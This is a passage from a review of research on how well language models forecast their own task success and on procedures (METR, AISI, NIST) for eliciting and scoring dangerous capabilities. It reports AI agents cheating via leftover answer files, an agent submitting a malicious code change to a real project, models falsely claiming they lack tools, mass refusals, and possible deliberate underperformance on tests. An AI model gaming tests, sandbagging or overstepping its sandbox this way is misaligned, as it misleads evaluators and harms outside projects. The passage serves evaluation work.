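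The researchers' first experiment used all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems. They showed each model a problem, told it not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve it correctly in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate run, the model attempted the problem. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-5.1) and Anthropic's Claude (up to Sonnet 4.5) families. They switched off written reasoning in the models that had it, because a model that reasons first may solve the problem before forecasting.

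Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC seemed to rise, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

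Claude's overconfidence may have fallen without its forecasting getting better. A model that always predicts 80% becomes less overconfident as its real success rate climbs towards 80%. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain this way, because AUROC doesn't depend on how close the average prediction is to the success rate.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

The second experiment tested whether models could use their forecasts, and whether experience would correct them. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench task. The model could accept or decline. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and was then told the result and its running total. The prompt included everything that had happened so far.

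To make each contract equally likely to be possible or impossible, the researchers took the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that none had. A series of nine contracts, each possible or impossible, can follow $2^9 = 512$ patterns, and the researchers ran every pattern once. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the few tasks that did not fit. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

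More generally, if a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it cannot, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

$$\frac{a - b}{2}$$

A model earns more by becoming more cautious only if most of the contracts it newly declines are impossible. If it becomes more cautious about all contracts, lowering $a$ and $b$ equally, it earns nothing extra.

Some models earned more by becoming more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it became more selective without getting better at ranking the tasks, which it could already do to some extent. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate and continued to earn roughly nothing.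 Greater general ability did not guarantee better learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

No model fully corrected its forecasts. After failing at half of their tasks, all still predicted success more than half the time on average, even though their instructions described accepting a contract and then failing as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be "more judicious in the future".

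The decisions themselves made sense given the forecasts. For each level of profit so far, the researchers looked for a cut-off percentage above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's choices. They also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off $t$, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if $u(w)$ is the value the model places on having earned $w$ dollars,

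$$t\,u(w+1) + (1-t)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

An agent that maximises expected profit has a cut-off $t$ of 50%. All the models were more cautious. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a cut-off of 80%. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -4$, so a lost dollar counts four times as much as a dollar gained. Sonnet 3.5's caution explains why a small fall in its forecasts led to a large fall in the number of contracts it accepted.

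Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models lost money because their forecasts were too high, not because they chose badly. The format may slightly exaggerate how well the models' decisions matched their forecasts, since each model wrote both on the same line and a "no" straight after "90%" would be odd. The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. All the original models could do the possible tasks and none could do the impossible ones, so a model could predict its own success by knowing only which tasks were hard for models in general.

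### Estimates during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts improve once it has started a task and seen what it involves. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. They told the model that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

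The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, and all ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), the last estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first.

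The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly at first on tasks they would solve, which improved their AUROC. Their confidence then also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, until their AUROC was worse than at the start. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reviewed their submitted work.

Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Blandfort and Pawar's study of self-description had a similar result. Switching on reasoning helped two of three larger models predict their results from the exact test items, but it helped their predictions about AI agents in general just as much.

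*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well models predict their own success. Three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. A second agent running the same model read the record of the work when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete, and forecast whether the attempt would succeed.

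In this set-up, confidence fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But the drop was a poor guide to which attempts would fail. Claude's forecasts fell slightly further on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Only Gemini's forecasts became better at separating successes from failures during the work, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

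Sonnet models grew more confident while doing a task, but Opus 4.5 grew less confident while reading about one. The two studies used different models, tasks and points of view, so it is hard to say which explains the opposite results. Seeing more of the work did not reliably make the forecasts more informative in either study.

### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts before the work began and after it was finished. The forecasting agent could explore the project's files both times, and after the work it could also see the proposed code change, but it could never run the code or its tests. They ordinarily asked the agent to review the finished change, but in one variant they told it to look for bugs in the change before giving its estimate.

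| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average forecast** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
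| **Brier score** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| After, bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

(The average forecasts for the first and last methods are the actual success rate plus the published overconfidence.) All nine Brier scores are above 0.25, so forecasting 50% for every task would have scored better than every model did with any method. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Of the forecasts for failed attempts, 62% were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

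All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. However, none of the differences is statistically significant. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after for Claude. Most of the intervals include 0.5, so the models may not have ranked these tasks better than chance.

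The bug hunt reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one failed attempt, the task was to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the output and gave it 25%.

The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for an ordinary review, and it is unclear whether it always produced real insight. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, much like subtracting a constant. Applying a standard statistical correction to the ordinary review worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30 for the bug hunt, but the correction requires a set of known results. Forecasts fell more on failures than on successes for Gemini (18 points against 5) and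 Claude (16 against 8), which is consistent with the reviewer finding real faults. With so few tasks, these differences could still be due to chance.

Consulting several models did not help either. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A bias toward their own solutions also does not explain the optimism. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

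Both coding studies use automatic tests to determine success. Overconfidence may look different in work without such tests, where it has been measured less. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 the task of improving on published AI research methods. The agent beat the supplied baselines in one of 15 runs, and the paper lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring faults. That is an observation of the agent's behavior, not a measured gap between forecasts and results.

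### Rating a whole skill or a single item

The forecasts so far concern one task at a time, but people more often ask a broader question, such as whether a model is good at analysing medical data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of question on 31 data tables from surveys, medicine, finance and other fields. A model had to estimate a probability for every row of each table, such as the probability that a patient has diabetes. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which here shows how well the model ranks the rows (the patients, say) rather than its own chances of success.

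Researchers described each prediction problem to the model and asked it to predict how well it would do, as an AUROC, as a score from 1 to 5, and as a number between 0 and 1. The predictions from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had almost no relation to their actual results, while GPT-4o's had some.

The models' outputs on individual rows were more useful. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated, often too high or too low across an entire problem, but the more extreme ones tended to be more accurate, especially on problems where the model did well overall. The spread of these probabilities was the best indicator of performance on a whole problem, accounting for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance between problems and 27% of the variation in Llama's. A model that gives nearly every patient the same risk is probably not telling them apart. This check can be done without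 knowing the correct answers, but the model still has to do the task, so the method is somewhere between asking the model and testing it.

Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns in the same tables. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between columns of the same table, and only 19% was between tables. Good results on one question about a set of medical records were little guarantee of good results on the next, which is a reason to distrust any broad claim of expertise.

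Broad self-ratings are not always too high. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error of its estimates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 |
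| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 |

The two small models overestimated themselves, while several of the newest ones underestimated themselves. Part of this difference arises because a model that is right 93% of the time cannot overestimate itself by more than seven points. That limit does not explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates averaged roughly 25%, about what random guessing would score on questions with four options. None of these studies compares forecasts with results on this kind of test for any newer models. The figures also don't directly measure how well models predict their success at coding, where the newest models with comparable figures are the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

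The wording of the question also matters. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate each finished answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Besides confidence, these included the effort the task took, the model's ability at it, and feelings such as pleasantness. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, while the ratings of feelings predicted very little. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, and confidence and ability worked best on recall. Choosing the best scale for each model raised AUROC by an average of between 7 and 10 points over confidence alone. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the best scale using the same results, and an evaluator with a new model would have to guess which one to use.

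In another test, models were allowed to decline hard questions before answering. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer everything, it got 28.2% right. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. Asking it to first consider its confidence raised this to 35.2%, and asking it to consider effort, ability and confidence together raised it to 41.5%, so most of its answers were still wrong. The same instructions raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 38.2% to 53.4%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 52.4% to 53.2%, because Gemini hardly ever declined.

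### Learning from results

If models' forecasts start out poor, feedback might improve them, but feedback in ordinary use is unreliable because users accept wrong answers, dispute right ones, or say nothing. Yin and colleagues simulated such feedback for 18 models. Each model answered 50 questions in a session and received comments from a simulated user who was well informed in three subjects and much less dependable in the others. The model then read the whole history and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

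For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were worse than the ones they gave with no history. GPT-5.5's average error grew from 14 to 16 points, and Qwen-Plus's grew from 19 to 44. The test is hard because 50 questions over 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject, and the score depends on accuracy in that same session.

With better feedback, the stronger models estimated their own accuracy closely. Given correct verdicts on 398 questions, GPT-5.5 was within 1.1 points on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro within 0.5, though Qwen2.5-7B was still off by 16.5. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, GPT-5.5's error rose to 28.5 points. A model that is right 93% of the time would be off by about 26 points if it took every verdict at face value, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been counting its "correct" verdicts. All 18 models correctly repeated their true accuracies when the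 researchers gave them the figures and asked for them back.

Training can improve these predictions more than a history in the prompt can. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's reply to "Do you know the answer?" consistent with its answers. In one example of the mismatch, a model correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

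Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the outcome of tasks with many steps. The tasks came from two text-based game environments, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and a simulated online shop, WebShop. At each step the model stated a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 when the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward for the forecast was

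$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward is one minus the Brier score. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the model states a probability of $c$, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, so overstating or understating the chance of success lowers the model's expected reward.

Before training, the model's confidence predicted success at close to chance level, with AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 in the three environments. After training on recorded attempts, they were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Some of that gain reflects the fact that longer attempts tend to fail. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model in two of the three environments. With the effects of those two factors removed, the trained model's AUROCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's were still near 0.5,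 so training had improved the model's predictions beyond what steps and length explain.

Hathidara also trained the model while it was acting in ALFWorld, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. Most of the improvement in ranking came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks the model would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was much harder. The model also had to learn its forecasts from a record of which attempts had succeeded, so somebody had to run the tasks first.

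## How is a capability probe run, step by step?

A model's score can easily come out too low if evaluators only give it tasks and count the passes. The software may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse by default or stop early with most of its budget unused. Evaluators need a procedure for finding these faults and deciding which to correct. The fullest public one is the set of elicitation guidelines METR published in March 2024. METR's companion protocol covers the rest of the evaluation, from choosing tasks to the final score.

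METR based its recommendations on its experience of testing models and described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or tested whether its categories of failure behave as it expected. Government bodies have since published guidance that fills some of the gaps.

An invented evaluation shows how the steps fit together. A team wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems.

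### Stating the capability and who might use it

The team narrows a vague question, such as "Can the model hack?", to one it can test, such as whether the model, working alone through a scaffold, can find a security flaw in a program or server and exploit it. *Best Practice* (July 2026) is a guide for independent evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators write down why they are running the evaluation, exactly which ability they are measuring, and which related abilities they are leaving out.

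The team must also decide which users it is worried about. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), malicious users vary in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the output, and in their computing power. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, can fine-tune it. Customers of an online service usually have less freedom, but a great many of them may be trying different prompts. METR adds that an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of training the model to fail these particular tests while it keeps most of the ability, and that active elicitation makes this harder to do.

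If the team is worried about a moderately skilled group that has stolen the model, it can switch off the safeguards and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, since the thieves could do the same. If the team is worried about an ordinary subscriber, it would leave the safeguards on, because a refusal would be an obstacle to that user. The International Network recommends that evaluators record whether the safeguards were on and justify the choice by the purpose of the evaluation.

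### Choosing tasks and setting some aside

The team picks "capture-the-flag" exercises, a standard format in computer security. Each hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and a program can check whether the model has found the flag. Scoring is harder when the output is an essay or a plan, and evaluators often have another language model grade it. The International Network recommends checking such grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

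The tasks should range from ones current models can already do to ones that would be alarming if a model could do them. If every task is too easy or too hard, scores will barely differ between models.

The team then divides the tasks into a *development set*, for improving the prompts and scaffold, and a *test set*, for the final score. After weeks of work on the same tasks, the prompts tend to include hints that help only with those tasks. METR made part of its task suite public for development and kept the rest private for testing. The International Network calls tuning on the final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

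It suggests using two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With few tasks, this split makes the final score imprecise. An evaluator with 50 tasks would have at most 15 for the final score, and a result of 7 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 70%. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. The team in this example has 200 tasks. It uses four for trying things out and 146 for tuning, and sets aside 50 for the final score.

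### Tools, scaffold and settings

METR recommends a scaffold that at minimum lets the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in the text it can process at once. It also recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the team should use the one that performs best. METR's companion protocol sets the budget for each task at no less than twice what a person would be paid to do it.

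AISI's protocol adds a baseline and a pilot study. The baseline is a score taken before any tuning, so the team can compare later changes with it. The techniques to try include prompting the model to break a task into parts, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

Some settings can change the result without anyone noticing. Different companies may serve the same model with different input length limits, or with its numbers stored less precisely to save money. The International Network therefore recommends recording the provider, reasoning effort and temperature, and comparing early results with published scores to check whether the copy being tested is degraded. Setting the temperature to zero does not make results repeatable, and METR has still seen large differences between runs.

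The agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code without affecting anything outside. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that an agent in one of its cyber evaluations had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. AISI stopped all related evaluations and shut down the runs within an hour of the alert.

### Tuning on the development set

The team now runs the model on the development tasks, finds out why it fails, makes changes and runs it again. The core of METR's method is to sort the failures into three kinds and treat each differently.

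| Kind of failure | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spurious**: easy to fix, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks | The software cuts off the instructions; the model refuses, or wrongly says that it lacks a tool | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch the fault and continue, or count the run as a pass |
| **Real**: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Try in good faith to fix it | Leave as a failure |
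| **Tradeoff**: easy to fix for this task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without tailoring the fix to these tasks, or decide to correct it run by run | Leave as a failure, unless the team decided to correct it run by run |

A model's false claim that it can't do a task counts as a spurious failure, so the team fixes the cause and runs the task again instead of believing the model. METR treats "laziness" the same way, such as when a model does part of a task and suggests that somebody else finish it. It also treats any gap in knowledge as spurious if one piece of text could fill it for every task. Such gaps include today's date, how the scaffold works, and what language models are generally good at. Evaluators who follow METR therefore put much of the self-knowledge that models lack into the prompt.

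Spurious habits recur, mostly err in the same direction, and are ones that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct. A model has a spurious problem if it always assumes that a hard task must contain a mistake, but a real one if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the tokens it will need. METR also lists poor calibration as a real failure. Overconfidence about coding tasks is hard to classify because it consistently errs in one direction, yet Barkan and colleagues found that feedback did not fully correct it in any model.

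Plain software bugs always count as spurious faults, but some faults that look like bugs count as tradeoffs. Suppose the browsing tool fails to display a website that a task requires. The team could add code for that site, and the model would pass, but the tool might still fail to display thousands of other sites.

Elicitation could go on forever, so METR gives a stopping rule. The team must deal with all the spurious failures on the development set. It can then stop once it has addressed every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, once it has addressed the five most important causes. The team can address a cause without fixing it, since a real failure may remain after an honest attempt. The limit of five is practical, not experimentally derived, and the team still has to decide what counts as one cause, since "poor use of tools" could be counted as one or as six.

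### Running the test set

The team freezes its prompts and scaffold and runs the model once on each of the 50 test tasks. The model passes 18, or 36%. The team reads the transcripts of the other 32 runs and finds that six failures are spurious: the software cut off the instructions in two, the model refused in two, it wrongly said that it had no network access in one, and one run crashed. The team fixes these problems and reruns the six tasks. The model passes four and genuinely fails the other two, bringing its total to 22, or 44%.

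METR would also allow the team to skip the reruns and count all six as passes. This is quicker, and any error would overstate the model's ability, which is usually safer than understating it when the ability is dangerous.

| Treatment of the six spurious failures | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| Fix and rerun them | 22 of 50 | 44% | 31% to 58% |
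| Count them all as passes | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35% to 61% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed score, $n$ the number of tasks and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

How the team handles faulty runs can determine what a developer can claim. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the model would pass fewer than half of such tasks. The upper end of the interval for the uncorrected score is 49.9%, so the developer can just barely make that claim. Once the team has repaired the six faulty runs, the upper end is 58%, and the developer can no longer make it.

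Under METR's companion protocol, a developer in that position can either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval falls below it. A developer who reruns them must correct for having chosen when to stop based on the results, because repeating the tasks until a result is favourable will sometimes produce one by luck.

How much the repeats help depends on what the score is meant to show. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variation between tasks in the model's chance of success, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variation between runs of the same task. If the team runs $n$ tasks $k$ times each, the variance of the score, as an estimate for similar tasks in general, is

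$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{n}$$

Repeated runs shrink only the second term. If the two kinds of variation are equal in the example, running every task five times would reduce the margin of error from about 14 percentage points to about 11. To learn more about similar tasks in general, the team mostly needs more tasks. If the team only wanted to know how the model does on these exact 50 tasks, the first term would not apply, and the five runs would reduce the margin from about 10 points to about 4. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates these two aims in AI 800-3, its February 2026 publication on the statistics of benchmark scores. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports NIST's view that the two measures may differ and need separate calculations.

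No confidence interval covers the judgements made in sorting the failures. If the team mistakes a real failure for a spurious one, the rerun gives the model a second try, and a model that passes a task 40% of the time will pass it at least once in two tries 64% of the time. Tradeoffs matter even more. Suppose nine of the other 26 failures are tradeoffs, and the team had decided during development to correct this kind of failure run by run. METR would let it count those nine and the six spurious failures as passes, for a score of 33 out of 50, or 66%. Two teams could follow the guidelines honestly with the same model and tasks and report 44% and 66%.

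### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's comments, the commands it gave and their output. METR wants someone to read the transcript of every test run that fell short of full marks and write down why it did. An outside reviewer can then check that each remaining failure has an acceptable explanation, such as that it never appeared during development or that the team tried to fix it then and could not.

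AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) describes what reading transcripts can reveal. AISI ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many more than 10,000 words long. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. AISI wanted to know whether such scores reflected what the models could do.

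AISI's researchers began by reading failed runs from ten of the tasks. They then used programs to count messages, commands and particular phrases in the transcripts, and had a language model label the messages in a smaller sample. They found the worst fault through one of the simplest measures, transcript length. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals. It had typed most of them into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks the model had never attempted.

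Other models gave up more gradually. After some early attempts, they said the task was impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote long summaries and stopped using their tools. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, even though their instructions were to use one every time. Two models also wrote very little reasoning, although AISI had set their reasoning effort to high.

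This kind of resignation is hard to place in METR's categories. METR counts giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, but it lists abandoning a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. A model may also give up because it has run out of useful ideas, in which case encouragement would not help. Finding out would require changing the prompt and running the tasks again. AISI did not do this, so its study shows that such faults are common in raw results, but not how much they lowered the scores. AISI had also checked the labelling model's work only by looking at some of the results.

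METR's rule about reading covers failures, but passes can be wrong too. A model may have memorised a published solution, or found an answer file left in the test environment. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that US government evaluators built to search transcripts for cheating so that they can correct it. If the team in the example found that two of its 22 passes came from a leftover answer file, its score would fall to 20 out of 50, or 40%.

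Removing passes can also make a dangerous model look safe, so METR recommends collecting specific evidence of memorisation, such as long word-for-word quotations from an existing solution, before excluding a task on which the model scored well. The same standard would make sense for other kinds of cheating.

Few teams can read thousands of long transcripts in full. The International Network accepts automated scanning as a supplement, provided people check a representative sample of the scanner's labels. After its August 2026 incident, AISI scanned all 122 runs automatically and also had experts read them.

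### Checking the result and signing it

METR lists several red flags that should make a team suspicious of its own score. If six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may be enough to do well. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the team may have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks and should try a less specialised version. A score that drops significantly after the team removes or repeats runs is evidence of gaming, because METR does not allow researchers to use their discretion to lower the total.

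The team should also look at how success changes with difficulty. METR expects a model to pass nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a fairly smooth fall in between. A different pattern can distort a summary score. METR's 2024 protocol calculates a time horizon in a simpler way than the fitted curve METR now uses. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours, with each level four times as long as the one below. The average success rates at the seven levels add up to a total $L$, and the horizon in hours is

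$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

One of METR's illustrative models passes 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and none at the top two. Its pass rates sum to 3.34, and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. Another model passes 100%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% across the seven levels. Its horizon is higher, at about 2.8 hours, even though it fails 30% of the tasks that take a person only 4 to 15 minutes. An evaluator who saw the second pattern should check whether poor elicitation is lowering the model's pass rates on easy tasks and whether guessing is raising them on hard ones.

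Next, the team checks the procedure by running it on a reference model whose abilities are well known, such as GPT-4, METR's example in 2024. If the model scores far below its known abilities, the procedure is probably at fault. A stricter check uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the team cannot recover the hidden ability without the password, it has reason to doubt that it would find a hidden ability in a new model.

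The final report explains why each failed run failed, lists the red flags, and describes how the team dealt with them. The team then declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin it has added is large enough to cover the gains that more elicitation, a larger model or more time might bring. The companion protocol judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result.

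A team that has made little effort to raise a model's score can honestly say that it knows of no easy improvement. METR's remedy is to check the declarations afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projections with what the model later does. If an outside team tries to raise the score and fails, that is much better evidence than the original team's signed declaration.

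### What the later guidance changes

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running evaluations that NIST released for public comment in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft came from a NIST centre that is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

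| Source | Main use | What it adds | What it leaves to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2024 | Agents that act on their own | Kinds of failure, a stopping rule, signed declarations | How to classify each failure, and whether to correct tradeoffs |
| AISI, July 2025 | AISI's own elicitation experiments | A baseline, a pilot study, sharing of negative results | The more creative side of designing prompts and scaffolds |
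| NIST, January 2026 (draft) | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Voluntary practices from objective to report | Whether benchmarks suit the purpose at all |
| International Network, July 2026 | Existing tests with automatic grading | Sizes for the three sets of tasks, settings to record, checks on automatic graders | What to do first when money is short |

METR, AISI and the International Network all want evaluators to keep tuning separate from final testing, check whether refusals or software faults affected the score, and record what they tried. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the documents are not independent. The International Network based its guide on the NIST draft, refers readers to AISI's protocol for more on dividing tasks, and lists METR's protocol as further reading on agents. NIST (2026) also says that the network members' consensus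 reflects much of NIST's own work.

Evaluators aim at different levels of performance. AISI wants to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. METR looks for the level a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, so that the evaluator doesn't have to do all of that work in advance. For the International Network, the right level depends on the purpose. A company choosing a customer-service model, for example, may only want to know how it will perform in ordinary use. Comparisons between models should always use the same scoring, but the prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

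They also differ on how to handle faults found during the test. METR specifies which failures a team may correct and how. The International Network recommends documenting each problem and judging whether it justifies a rerun, which gives the team more discretion. However, its guide does not cover agents in detail, and METR's categories are most useful for agents, because long runs with many tools can go wrong in more ways than a single answer.

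### Writing the plan down first

A probe leaves so much to judgement that a team could make its choices after seeing which ones produce a convenient score. To address the same problem, many researchers in medicine and psychology now use *preregistration*, which means filing their plan in a time-stamped archive before they collect data. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI evaluations. In its six-phase protocol, evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all of this before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. They can still depart from the plan, but the final report must list and explain every change. The registration can stay private if publishing it would be risky.

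The International Network describes preregistration as best practice. In its version, evaluators also draft the results report and have it approved before they start work with the model. Carro and colleagues note that AISI already preregisters evaluations and has said this speeds up its work while maintaining quality.

*PREP-Eval* focuses mainly on developers who report only their most flattering results. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the convenient result is often a low score, and a registered plan guards against selective reporting in either direction. There is still little evidence that registration is useful in AI. Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, but fitting a finished study into the form cannot show whether registering it in advance would have changed the result. A dishonest team could also run the evaluation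 first and register the plan later. Carro and colleagues suggest public feedback as a deterrent, because a team that had already finished would find it awkward if reviewers required even a small change.

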